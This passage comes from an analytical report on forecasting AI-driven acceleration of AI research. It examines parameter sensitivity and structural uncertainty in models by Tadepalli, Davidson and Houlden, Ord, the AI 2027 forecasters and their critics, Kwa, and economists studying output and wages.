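The capability inputs (g_h, s, k and σ) also matter more than the table suggests, though their first-order indices add up to only 0.05. A recalculation with Tadepalli's formulas and ranges shows that if a forecaster knew the growth of both efficiency and research effort exactly, about a quarter of the variance would remain, all of it from these four inputs. They determine the outcome only when efficiency returns are above 1, because below that the explosion fails whatever their values. A sensible research plan would measure efficiency first and then, if it turned out to be growing fast, move on to capability.

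### Why 49 per cent is not a probability

Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is a share of draws, not the probability of an explosion. He chose the input distributions to span the published evidence, not to express how likely he thinks each value is. The growth rates also come from different periods. His main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff figures start in late 2022.

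The share also depends on the model being right, and the model leaves out two effects that could matter a great deal. A shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held. AI that was far better than any person at choosing research directions could cause an explosion that the model wouldn't predict, because such skill enters the model only as greater efficiency on one task.

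Readers can also learn little about the quality of the evidence from a share near one half. If the central estimate is close to the tipping point, about half the draws will be on each side however wide the distribution is, so a forecaster with excellent data and one with very poor data could report almost the same share. Halving the spread in efficiency growth raises the share of explosions only from 49 to about 53 per cent, and doubling the original spread lowers it to about 46 per cent.

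The figure chosen for research effort has a larger influence. The top of Tadepalli's range for g_R, 1.15, comes from an estimate that includes computing power for experiments. He set the bottom, 0.64, the same distance below the central value. Using only the upper half of that range lowers the share of explosions to about 35 per cent. But he also cites growth of 23 per cent a year in research and engineering staff across the whole sector, and using that as g_R would raise the central efficiency returns to about 4.4.

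### One source at a time

Tadepalli's efficiency input combines four estimates. Half the weight goes to one by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who studied how fast the computing power needed for a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions has fallen. They inferred this from the prices of openly available models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Theirs is the only estimate of the four that measures efficiency in running AI, as the input should, but it covers few models over a short period. The other three concern training and have a weight of one-sixth each.

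The table shows what happens if a forecaster trusts just one of these sources. The last column is this report's own calculation. It keeps Tadepalli's other inputs unchanged and uses each source's margin of error, except in the last row, which uses the margin Tadepalli assigned to that source.

| Source of the efficiency estimate | Annual rate | Efficiency returns | Share of draws with an explosion |
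|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running language models | 1.17 | 1.36 | about 64% |
| Computing power for training language models | 0.99 | 1.15 | about 58% |
| Computing power for training vision models | 0.92 | 1.07 | about 49% |
| Training improvements that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.10 | practically 0% |

The lowest estimate also comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without particular improvements. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but nearly all of it came from changes that help more as models get larger. The improvements that helped equally at every scale made models only about 2.6 times as efficient over those 11 years.

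Whether 0.09 is a reasonable input for a software explosion depends on how much researchers can still improve AI at its present scale. If most gains require larger training runs, efficiency growth could drop sharply once the supply of chips stops growing. But today's runs are already enormous, so researchers might find many more improvements that work at this size. The 0.09 estimate also excludes those improvements, so it is probably too low. An experiment that held scale fixed at the current frontier would be far more useful than another average of existing estimates.

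Tadepalli's averaging also hides how far apart the four rates are. He centred his distribution on their weighted average and set its width to the weighted average of their margins of error, so the width reflects only the uncertainty within each estimate. As a result, the distribution assigns almost no probability to a rate as low as 0.09, even though that is one of the four rates he averaged.

An alternative is to choose a source at random for each draw, with the same weights, and then draw a rate from that source's distribution. This gives an explosion in about 50 per cent of draws, almost the same as before. But it includes a one-in-six chance that efficiency growth is far too slow for an explosion, whatever the other inputs are, which strengthens the case for measuring efficiency growth.

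### Guesses in a formal model

Tadepalli could calibrate his inputs to data on existing AI. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought ran a Monte Carlo analysis of how much progress would follow once AI could do all AI research, a more speculative question. Their scenario replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and held computing power fixed from then on.

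Their three main parameters were the initial speed-up in software progress, the return to research (r), and the distance to the limit of what software can achieve. They gave the speed-up a log-uniform distribution from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. For r and the distance to the limit, they used the ranges given earlier, with a log-uniform distribution for r and a uniform one for the distance. They also varied how much faster progress becomes when AI labour doubles, using a log-uniform distribution, but considered this less important.

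Their results compare progress after automation with the recent pace of AI progress from software and hardware combined:

| Amount of progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden recommend rounding all these numbers to one significant figure. Because they attribute half of recent progress to software, three years of progress in this table requires six years' worth of software improvement.

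The derivation of r shows how much judgement went into the inputs. It starts with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision and doubles it because better training also makes AI more capable. An allowance for improvements after initial training raises it to about 4. The estimate is then reduced to 3 because the supply of experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because the scale of hardware would be fixed, and to 1.2 because ideas would have become harder to find by then. Each step has a reason, but a different opinion about any one of them could change the final figure a lot. The range of 0.4 to 3.6 is simply 1.2 divided and multiplied by three.

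One reader objected that the evidence didn't justify so much formal modelling. Part of the estimated distance to the limit, for example, came from a guess that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm could make learning 3 to 30 times as efficient. The reader asked why the figure shouldn't be 300, or 3 million, and worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

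Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code, and that most of the paper's length came from estimating the inputs from several angles. He agreed that this guess was especially ungrounded and that the uncertainty about the limit was much wider than the simulation's range. He also removed the word "exactly" from a description of how dramatic the explosion would be. But he argued that dropping the simulation would have made the reasoning less transparent, because readers could no longer put in their own numbers and see what changed.

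A later test supports both of them. After another reader questioned the upper limit, Davidson reran the model with a limit of up to 16 orders of magnitude beyond human learning instead of 10. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changed, but the chance of fitting in ten years rose from roughly 15 per cent to roughly 25. The ten-year figure therefore depends heavily on a guess, as the critic feared, but the three-year figure doesn't, and showing this required the formal model.

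### How the choice of distribution changes the answer

Even when the range stays the same, the shape of a distribution can affect the results more than most of the evidence behind it. With Forethought's log-uniform distribution for r, 58 per cent of draws are above the tipping point of 1. A uniform distribution over the same range, 0.4 to 3.6, would put 81 per cent above it. For the initial speed-up, the same switch would raise the median from 8 to 17. A log-uniform distribution is usually the better choice for a multiplier because it treats doubling and halving the best guess symmetrically, but the modeller should run both and report the difference.

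Sobol indices depend on these choices too. Hart and Gremaud tested this on a pollution model with nine uncertain inputs, giving each a uniform distribution within 30 per cent of its central value. The strength of the pollution source was the most important input. They then looked for changes to the distributions, within the same ranges, that would alter its total-effect index the most. In the least favourable case they found, source strength fell from first to fifth in importance.

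Part of that change came from the distributions of other inputs. Hart and Gremaud illustrate this with a formula in which one input has a large effect only when a second input is close to zero. Making near-zero values of the second input more common raises the first input's index, although nothing about the first input has changed. Their method checks for this by reweighting the existing results, without running the model again, so it takes little computation even for a slow simulation.

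Tadepalli's ranking is similarly sensitive. If new data halved the spread of the efficiency distribution, the first-order index for efficiency would fall from 0.45 to about 0.25, by the same recalculation as before. The index for research effort would rise from 0.11 to about 0.28 and narrowly rank first. The ranking is therefore useful for choosing what to measure next, but it can change after that measurement.

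Correlations are harder to check because modellers rarely have data on them. Tadepalli drew his inputs independently, reasoning that they came from unrelated sources. But efficiency growth and software's share of horizon growth both depend on how fast algorithms improve, so a draw with very slow efficiency growth should usually have a low software share too. Ignoring this correlation probably makes little difference to his headline result. Efficiency passes in 56 per cent of draws and capability in 85 per cent, so both pass in between 41 and 56 per cent of draws, however the two are related.

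Davidson and Houlden made a more consequential choice when they drew r independently of p, the response of progress to extra AI labour. Because r equals p divided by β, a high value of p then implies a high value of β. They defended this choice on the grounds that the best evidence concerns the ratio, as it does for λ and β.

Correlation between inputs also means that first-order indices no longer divide the variance into separate parts, and that T can be smaller than S. Hart and Gremaud note that T is still useful because it measures the error that remains when the model is approximated as well as possible without the parameter.

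Finally, the ranking depends on the forecast date. *The Role of Bifurcations in Parameter Estimation* (2026), which studies a model of vegetation with tipping points, calculates Sobol indices at a series of times. The same approach is useful for the one-line model dA/dt = k A^E. Suppose that efficiency, A, initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year, that the starting speed k could be up to 20 per cent higher or lower, and that the total elasticity E is between 0.9 and 1.1. After one year, k explains about 93 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of A, but after five years, E explains almost two-thirds of it. A forecaster who ranked the parameters by their effect on next year's progress would therefore concentrate on measuring k, which would hardly improve her five-year forecast.

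## Testing the equations as well as the numbers

A Monte Carlo analysis changes the parameter values in every draw but keeps the same equations, so it can't show whether the equations are right. Uncertainty about the equations is called structural uncertainty, and it can be larger than the uncertainty in all the parameters combined.

To test how much a forecast depends on the form of an equation, a modeller replaces that equation with a plausible alternative, refits the parameters to the same data and compares the forecasts. Without refitting, the two versions may start from different growth rates, and she can't tell how much of the difference between the forecasts comes from that. If she replaces several equations at once, she can't tell which one mattered. When both versions fit the past but forecast different futures, she needs evidence about which equation is right, because better parameter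 estimates won't help.

### Explosive growth without an infinity

In the power-law equation, dA/dt = kA^E, algorithmic efficiency, A, reaches infinity in finite time whenever the total elasticity, E, is above 1. Ord tests how much this result depends on the power law by replacing it with a general function, dA/dt = f(A). The time A takes to reach infinity is then the integral of 1/f(A) from its current value to infinity, so A reaches infinity in finite time only if that integral is finite.

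For f(A) = A log A, the integral is infinite, so A is finite on every date. A still grows faster than any exponential, because its logarithm grows exponentially. Ord suggests this could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes slightly more when there are more of them, in proportion to log A. Total progress is then proportional to A log A.

The total elasticity of this function is 1 + 1/log A, which is always above 1 but falls towards 1 as A grows. So an E above 1 today doesn't by itself imply that A will later reach infinity. For example, dA/dt = kA(1 + 0.1 log A) starts with an E of 1.1. If growth starts at a rate that would triple A in a year if that rate held steady, A grows 3.2-fold in the first year, the same as under the power law with an E of 1.1. After five years, A has grown 1,500-fold, compared with 2,900-fold under the power law. At 9.1 years, when the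 power law reaches infinity, A has grown about 29 million-fold.

Few functions lie between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in finite time, and Ord admits that duplicated research or ideas becoming harder to find could easily push the real process out of that narrow range. He considers delay more important.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

A differential equation assumes that better AI speeds up research immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy each improvement before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. It ranges from seconds for an AI that rewrites the software tools around it, to months for a new training run, to decades for a new way of printing chips.

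If the generation time has a minimum, only a finite number of trips can happen before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so A can't reach infinity however strong the feedback is. A can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period. Trips of 1 year, ½ year, ¼ year and so on would fit into two years, but trips of 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year and so on wouldn't fit into any finite period, because their total grows without limit.

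The table shows how this affects a forecast with an E of 1.5. The figures are this report's own calculations and assume that each trip adds the current speed multiplied by the generation time. The starting speed in each row is refitted so that all the versions agree after one year.

| Generation time | Growth in 1 year | In 1.5 years | In 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9-fold | 32-fold | already infinite |
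| 1 month | 4.9-fold | 24-fold | about 1,800-fold |
| 3 months | 4.9-fold | 19-fold | about 180-fold |
| 6 months | 4.9-fold | 16-fold | about 80-fold |

With a delay in the equation, A no longer becomes infinite in finite time, but it still grows explosively. Even with a generation time of six months, A grows about 25,000-fold in three years. But a forecaster who leaves out a three-month delay will predict that A becomes infinite at a time when it has actually grown less than 200-fold.

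Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. He considers it plausible that progress would instead go through four phases: exponential growth at the pace of human research, acceleration while AI shortens the generation time, faster exponential growth once the generation time reaches its minimum, and a leveling off as A nears some upper limit. A forecaster who accepts this needs to estimate the shortest possible generation time and the upper limit, rather than the date when A would become infinite. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

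Ord also warns that nobody can confirm or rule out an infinity from measurements over a limited period, because an infinity depends on how f(A) behaves at every higher level of A. If monthly growth rose from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and kept rising in the same way, A would accelerate forever without reaching infinity. Such acceleration could still be dangerous. He notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of human-paced progress every year.

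### Software gains that depend on hardware

Many takeoff models calculate effective compute by multiplying algorithmic efficiency by the computing power used for training, T:

capability = A × T

In this equation, making an algorithm ten times as efficient has the same effect as using ten times as many chips, at any scale. The retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are evidence against that, because nearly all the efficiency gains came from changes that help more at larger scales.

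Such changes can look like continuing research progress when there is none. Suppose a new design saves more computing power in larger training runs, with an elasticity of 0.25, and training runs grow fourfold a year. The saving then grows by 41 per cent a year, or 32-fold in a decade, even if nobody improves the design again. A modeller who attributes all of that gain to research will expect it to continue after training runs stop growing, but it would stop immediately.

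An extreme alternative captures the idea in one line:

capability = min(A, T) × T

"Min" means the smaller of the two, in units chosen so that T is also the highest efficiency that the hardware can support. Suppose A and T both start at 1 and triple every year. After three years, capability is 729 in either equation, so no amount of data from this period could distinguish them. Now suppose that chips stop growing but A keeps tripling. After another three years, the simple product has reached about 19,700, but the alternative still gives 729, because the limit is now T. (It is also generous to assume that A would keep tripling when the AI systems helping to improve it have stopped getting better.)

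Once A exceeds T, the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency is zero, so the loop through AI capability disappears. In the earlier invented example, the direct loop had a strength of 0.5 and the loop through capability had a strength of 0.6, so E drops from 1.1 to 0.5. A software intelligence explosion is then possible only if the direct loop is strong enough on its own.

The same equation also gives hardware a larger effect on capability. If software keeps up, doubling the chips quadruples capability, whereas in the simple product one of those two doublings comes from software. So this equation predicts less progress than the simple product when the number of chips is fixed, but it can predict a stronger response when a feedback loop supplies more chips.

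Reality probably lies between the extremes, and where the limit lies matters as much as whether it exists. If today's algorithms have reached only a tenth of the efficiency that current hardware can support, their efficiency could keep tripling each year for about two years after computing power stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues doubt a self-sustaining acceleration partly because algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing computing power. Measurements at several scales would test the equation, because the simple product predicts the same percentage saving at each scale.

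### When a bottleneck turns an explosion into a spurt

A model can also go wrong by treating AI development as one process when it has several parts. If training has two parts, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, the computing power they need adds up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

In the earlier example of a growth spurt, each part started with half the computing power. A less obvious case is when AI can improve nearly everything. Suppose the part that AI can improve uses 90 per cent of the computing power at first, so A₁ is 1.11, A₂ is 10 and A is 1. Overall efficiency can then rise up to tenfold. Suppose also that A₁ grows faster as A rises, in proportion to the square root of A, and that A starts growing at a rate that would triple it in a year.

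The total elasticity is 1.39 at the start, so progress accelerates. The table compares this model with a power law that has the same starting speed and a constant E of 1.39.

| Time | Two-part model | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.84-fold | 1.86-fold |
| 1 year | 3.8-fold | 4.2-fold |
| 2 years | 9.4-fold | about 140-fold |
| 2.4 years | less than 10-fold | already infinite |

After six months the two differ by less than 1 per cent, too little for any existing measurement to detect. The two-part model produces a growth spurt, in which the growth rate rises by 35 per cent over 11 months and then starts to fall because E drops below 1 when A has grown 3.3-fold.

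At that point growth has just peaked, so a modeller watching only A would see nothing wrong, but the share of computing power used by the part that AI can't improve has risen from 10 to 33 per cent. A company could see this bottleneck forming before progress slowed if it tracked how its computing power and its researchers' time were divided among the stages of development.

A spurt can still matter, and Cunningham and colleagues would consider even a temporary acceleration notable.

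### A forecast that depended on the shape of a curve

The best-documented dispute about the structure of an AI forecast concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. Its timelines model predicted when an AI company would develop a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply.

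The simpler of its two methods extended the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. The horizon for an 80 per cent success rate started at 15 minutes and took 4.5 months to double. The forecasters gave substantial weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to a finite total:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

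So the horizon becomes infinite after less than four years, whatever it was at the start. This also makes the definition of a superhuman coder surprisingly unimportant. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that such an AI would need a horizon of 10 years, while a colleague put the requirement at a month and a half. With doublings of constant length, the higher requirement delays the forecast by 28 months. With shrinking ones it adds only about eight. (Both figures assume 2,000 working hours a year and leave out any help from AI.)

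In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a long critique of the model. The 10 per cent figure had no uncertainty range, although it was one of the numbers that most affected the model's results. Titotal also found that the version labelled "exponential" was not exponential, because a separate equation made research speed up as AI improved.

titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points to show how little the data constrain forecasts. The curves fit almost equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other reached a horizon of a few months. By also varying which data points to trust, titotal produced six forecasts for when a superhuman coder would arrive, ranging from less than a year away to never.

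Titotal then ran the model backwards in time. It implied that AI had sped up progress by about two-thirds since 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated a speedup of only 3 to 30 per cent from AI tools.

The forecasters' reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, traced the failed backward run largely to a bug in how the code interpolated AI's contribution to research. Fixing the bug delayed the forecast date by about nine months. After they also addressed problems found by another critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few improvements of their own, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 per cent. The forecasters paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

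They agreed that many curves fit the data, but kept the curve in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last, and thought they should have given it more than the original weight of 45 per cent. They argued that AI much more capable than people would outperform them at tasks of every length, so its horizon would be infinite. If it got there with a finite amount of effective compute, the doublings would have to speed up at some point. They also argued that very long tasks mainly require planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can handle a 1,000-year project needs few new skills for a 2,000-year one.

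These arguments give reasonable support for the idea that doublings will eventually get faster. They don't show that the speed-up has already begun or that it is 10 per cent per doubling, and the forecast depends on both. METR also scores AI on its absolute success rate, so an AI could beat people at tasks of every length and still have a finite horizon if its success rate kept falling on longer tasks. As Ord points out, an infinite horizon might mean only that an AI had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's test but still lacked other skills, such as learning continually.

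The forecasters also rejected titotal's advice not to base life decisions on such models. They replied that someone deciding whether to start law school has to assume something about the future of AI, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is a fair reason to build the model but a weaker reason to rely on its median, which moved by more than two years after other people checked the work.

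### What changed in the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the same group released a new model, which it describes in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). One trip round its main loop has five steps:

1. Training compute multiplied by software efficiency gives effective compute.
2. Effective compute determines the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The forecasters set the level needed for full automation by extending the time-horizon trend.
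3. Human and AI coding work combine with computing power to produce experiments. Both combinations allow for bottlenecks, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, of about 0.33 between coding tasks and 0.87 between coding and computing power.
4. Research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much researchers learn from each one.
5. The resulting research effort raises software efficiency, with ideas becoming harder to find as in Jones's equation.

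The model's first milestone is an "automated coder" that could replace all of a company's coding staff. The next is an AI that also matches the best human researcher's taste, and the last is superintelligence. In the median case, improvements in taste alone wouldn't sustain an acceleration after full automation, because each doubling of research speed would take 20 per cent longer than the last. But in 38 per cent of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

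With all parameters at their medians, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, using shrinking doublings. The new one predicts December 2031. The AI Futures Project gives a rough breakdown of those five years:

| Change | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mainly for time-horizon growth | about 1 year later |
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | about 2 years later |
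| Slower growth of computing power and staff | about 1 year later |
| Research also needs computing power for experiments | about 1 year later |

About three of the five years came from changes to how the model represents research. The old version implicitly assumed that software progress doesn't get harder, so a lasting twofold boost to research would double the growth rate of efficiency forever. It also included larger speed-ups from AI on the way to full coding automation, partly because of the bug. The delay is a little over three years compared with the old version with constant doublings, which predicted September 2028. The group says these modelling improvements changed its views more than the new data did.

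The revision did not fix the model's sensitivity to a few parameters. In the published sensitivity analysis and experiments with the model's online version, the forecast date for the automated coder depends heavily on how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. It also depends on the current doubling time and on the horizon that full coding automation requires. The time from there to superintelligence depends most on how fast research taste improves as effective compute grows.

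Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, found that switching to constant doublings moved his date for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. When he also assumed a four-month doubling time, in line with the recent trend, constant doublings gave 2030. The shape of the curve therefore matters much less if the horizon is already growing quickly, and a test that varied only the shape would miss this interaction.

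Both forecasters adjusted the results by judgement. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and a possible shortage of data. He was glad to have made a similar adjustment to an earlier forecast, from the end of 2028 to 2030. Kokotajlo added one year. These adjustments are crude, but leaving them out would mean assuming that the equations are right. In January 2026 the group corrected another mistake, which made the forecast for a superhuman coder slightly later and takeoff a bit slower.

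### A much simpler model with a similar date

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tested the structure more radically by reducing the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to 8 in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He objected in particular to the original model's dependence on time horizons, since changing how much easier each doubling of the horizon gets could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

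His model has no time horizons and no separate research taste. The share of research tasks that AI can do, f, rises along an S-shaped curve with effective compute but never reaches 100 per cent. People do the remaining tasks, and no amount of AI labour can substitute for them. Software efficiency, S, grows according to

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α C^ζ S^(1−β)

where L is human labour, C is computing power, and α and ζ measure how much each contributes. If AI does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the labour available for each.

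Most of these changes make the forecast more conservative. One makes it less so by setting σ between labour and computing power to exactly 1 instead of slightly less, which means that neither can completely block progress. The median date for automating 99 per cent of AI research is 2032. METR reports that only two parameters change this date much: how quickly ideas get harder to find, and how much effective compute must grow to automate more tasks. The relative weight of labour and computing power has little effect because both inputs grow rapidly.

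AI progress never passes the tipping point in Kwa's simulations, so it never sustains its own acceleration. The total elasticity E in his model is 1 − β + αvf, where v measures how quickly automation responds to effective compute. Even the most favourable values he allows (0.3 for β, 0.35 for α and 0.67 for v) keep E below 0.94. The simulations still reach 99 per cent automation because the model takes continued growth in computing power as an input. A forecaster can therefore predict near-complete automation in the early 2030s without claiming that AI research has passed the tipping point. What happens afterwards, or if the supply of chips stops growing, depends much more on E.

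Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification, and that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. The similar dates are only some evidence for this, because he changed many equations together and took most of the parameter values from educated guesses, so the effects of different changes could have cancelled out. He also removed the parameter that could move the date by 21 years, which narrowed the range of forecasts without resolving the uncertainty about that parameter. He expects direct measurements of uplift to do better than time horizons, but the existing surveys of uplift disagree widely too.

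The two models also share some of their most doubtful assumptions. Both take the growth of computing power as given and multiply software efficiency by computing power, so neither would show a stall if software gains depended on larger training runs.

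## Forecasts of output, wages and jobs

The AI Futures Model and Kwa's simpler version take computing power as given, but revenue from selling AI pays for part of it. A model that forecasts output and wages has to connect AI to the economy, which adds feedback loops that a model of software research leaves out.

### How money closes the loop

Better AI raises output, some of that output pays for chips and data, and those improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this loop is already running if output is measured as an AI company's revenue. They think the loop could speed up AI even if GDP hardly changed.

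Several stocks now accumulate at once, so a single total elasticity no longer describes the whole system. Davidson and colleagues derived a condition for accelerating growth that works for any number of stocks. The modeller first makes a table of elasticities, each giving the percentage by which one stock's yearly addition rises when that stock or another is 1 per cent larger. The modeller then looks for a mix of increases, say 1 per cent in one stock and ¼ per cent in another, that raises every yearly addition by the same multiple of the increase in its own stock. If that multiple, called the dominant eigenvalue of the table, is above 1, the additions rise by a larger percentage than the stocks and growth accelerates.

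For the loops described here, Cunningham and colleagues reduce the condition to a sum of three terms. In simplified notation, it is

bc/(1 − a) + yt + cyx/(1 − a) > 1

As in the formula for E, a and b measure how the yearly improvement in algorithms responds to efficiency and to capability, and c measures how capability responds to efficiency. The other three are new:

- y is the percentage rise in output when capability rises by 1 per cent.
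- t is the percentage rise in capability when training computing power and data both rise by 1 per cent.
- x is the percentage rise in the yearly improvement when computing power for experiments and for running AI researchers rises by 1 per cent.

To derive the sum, suppose that capability has been growing by 1 per cent a year for a long time. Output then grows by y per cent a year. If companies invest a constant share of output, their stocks of chips and data also end up growing by y per cent a year. Better AI and more research chips make algorithmic efficiency grow by (b + xy)/(1 − a) per cent a year, where dividing by 1 − a accounts for the effect of past discoveries on new ones. Efficiency, training chips and data together then raise capability by c(b + xy)/(1 − a) + yt per cent a year. If that is more than the original 1 per cent, growth speeds up.

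The condition requires a and yt each to be below 1, because otherwise one loop would sustain itself without the others. It also requires 1 per cent more output to add 1 per cent more chips and data each year, but more spending doesn't always produce proportionally more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

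### Three weak loops that add up to a strong one

The figures below are invented and use a = 0.5, b = 0.15, c = 2, y = 0.1, t = 2.5 and x = 0.5.

| Loop | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI improves algorithms | 0.15 × 2 / 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Higher output buys training chips and data | 0.1 × 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Higher output buys chips for research | 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Total | | 1.05 |

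No single loop has an elasticity close to 1, and a modeller who studied only software would find a total of 0.8 and predict that progress fizzles out. Including the economic loops raises the total above 1, so progress accelerates. This conclusion is sensitive to y, which is set at 0.1. The break-even value is about 0.089, and if y were 0.08, the total would be only 0.96.

The total also says little about speed. In this example, the table of elasticities looks like this:

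| | Effect on the yearly gain in efficiency | Effect on the yearly addition to chips and data |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more efficiency | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 1% more chips and data | 0.875% | 0.25% |

If efficiency rises by 1 per cent and chips and data by 0.26 per cent, each yearly addition rises by about 1.026 times as much as its stock. So the dominant eigenvalue is 1.026, while the three terms add up to 1.05. The two numbers always pass 1 together, as r and E did in the software model, but neither works in the earlier formula for the blow-up time. Suppose efficiency triples in the first year and chips and data start out growing by 31 per cent a year, so that both growth rates rise in step. Efficiency then reaches infinity after about 59 years, whereas the one-stock formula would have given 18 with a value of 1.05.

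Cunningham and colleagues calibrated only the software loop, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. But a slow loop can still lead to a singularity (infinite growth at a definite date) when the other loops fall just short of producing one. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation of other sectors produce a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so the six years don't include the time needed to get there.

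### How strong the economic loops are now

The first of the three terms is the same quantity as r × e × c in the earlier calibration, which was 0.56 for a fourfold uplift and threefold efficiency growth. The economic loops would therefore have to contribute at least 0.44 for progress to accelerate on its own.

Existing estimates allow a rough calculation of what that would take. I assume that capability rises by 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) per unit of log training compute, that r is 1, and that computing power has a weight of two-thirds in research effort. I leave out data, for which there are almost no figures. Each 1 per cent of extra output per ECI point then adds about 0.065 through training and 0.043 through research, for a total of 0.108. The break-even value is about 4 per cent more output per ECI point.

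The two figures calculated earlier for the response of output lie far apart, on either side of it. The executives' forecasts implied 0.03 per cent per point, which would add 0.003 to the sum. AI companies' revenue implied 12 per cent per point, which would add about 1.2 and put the system past the tipping point even if AI gave no help with research.

Both figures need adjusting before they are used in a long-range forecast. The executives were predicting only the next three years. An AI company can triple its revenue by drawing money that people used to spend on other things, but a whole economy can't grow that way. If AI companies' spending started at 1 per cent of world output and tripled every year while output stood still, it would exceed world output in a little over four years. Cunningham and colleagues cite a forthcoming argument by Basil Halperin that AI investment could "run out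 of GDP" in this way. A modeller who uses revenue for y should make y fall towards the economy-wide figure as the AI industry grows. How quickly it falls would be another unmeasured parameter.

### Why AI research could accelerate while output doesn't

So far, capability has been a single number, so AI that gets better at research also gets better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues instead separate the narrow capabilities used in AI research from the broad ones that raise output. Without the economic loops, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration doesn't include broad capabilities, because nothing in AI research then depends on them.

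Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how the benefit they get from better algorithms changes over time. This benefit is an elasticity, and the percentage by which it changes when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent is called a superelasticity. Broad capabilities accelerate if

E + superelasticity > 1

Suppose E is 1.2 and the superelasticity is −0.3. When efficiency has improved a thousandfold, its growth rate has risen fourfold. But the elasticity of broad capabilities with respect to efficiency has fallen to an eighth of its starting value, so broad capabilities are growing only half as fast as they were at first. Observers at an AI company would therefore see an explosion while those at a statistics office saw a slowdown.

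Cunningham and colleagues find a negative superelasticity plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Larger training runs might be enough to surpass people at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result quickly, while a shortage of data holds AI back elsewhere. They admit that dividing work so cleanly into these two kinds is a strong simplification. Much of mathematics and programming is also easy to check, so a narrow acceleration could still greatly affect parts of the economy. It could also spread to other work if, for instance, a system built to score well on benchmarks discovered how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost any job.

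This makes y harder to estimate. If most of the tests in a capability index measure coding and mathematics, a narrow acceleration will raise the index without raising output as much as usual, and a value of y estimated from earlier years will be too high during the acceleration.

### Weak links and wages

Even AI with broad capabilities might not raise output much while people still have to do some of the tasks. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) study these tasks as "weak links". Benjamin Jones (2025) concludes that AI's effect on a field of research depends mainly on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The same three quantities matter for output.

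The following calculation assumes that AI has unlimited productivity at its share of tasks. It treats all tasks as equally important, leaves out capital and sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, to 0.61, the central value that Tadepalli took from *GATE*. Each cell shows the largest possible rise in output.

| Share of tasks AI does | Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks | Displaced workers stop working |
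|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 50% | 5.9-fold | 3-fold |
| 90% | about 370-fold | about 37-fold |

Lowering σ to 0.3 reduces the bottom row to 27-fold and 2.7-fold. Growth in output also depends on how productive AI is at the tasks it does. If AI does 20 per cent of tasks but only doubles output in each, total output rises by 12 per cent when workers do not move to other tasks. Economists who agree on which tasks AI will take over can therefore still make very different growth forecasts.

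Weak links also protect wages. In the table, AI's work is so plentiful that it costs almost nothing, so in a competitive market nearly all income would go to the people doing the remaining tasks. Their pay would rise with output until AI could do those tasks too.

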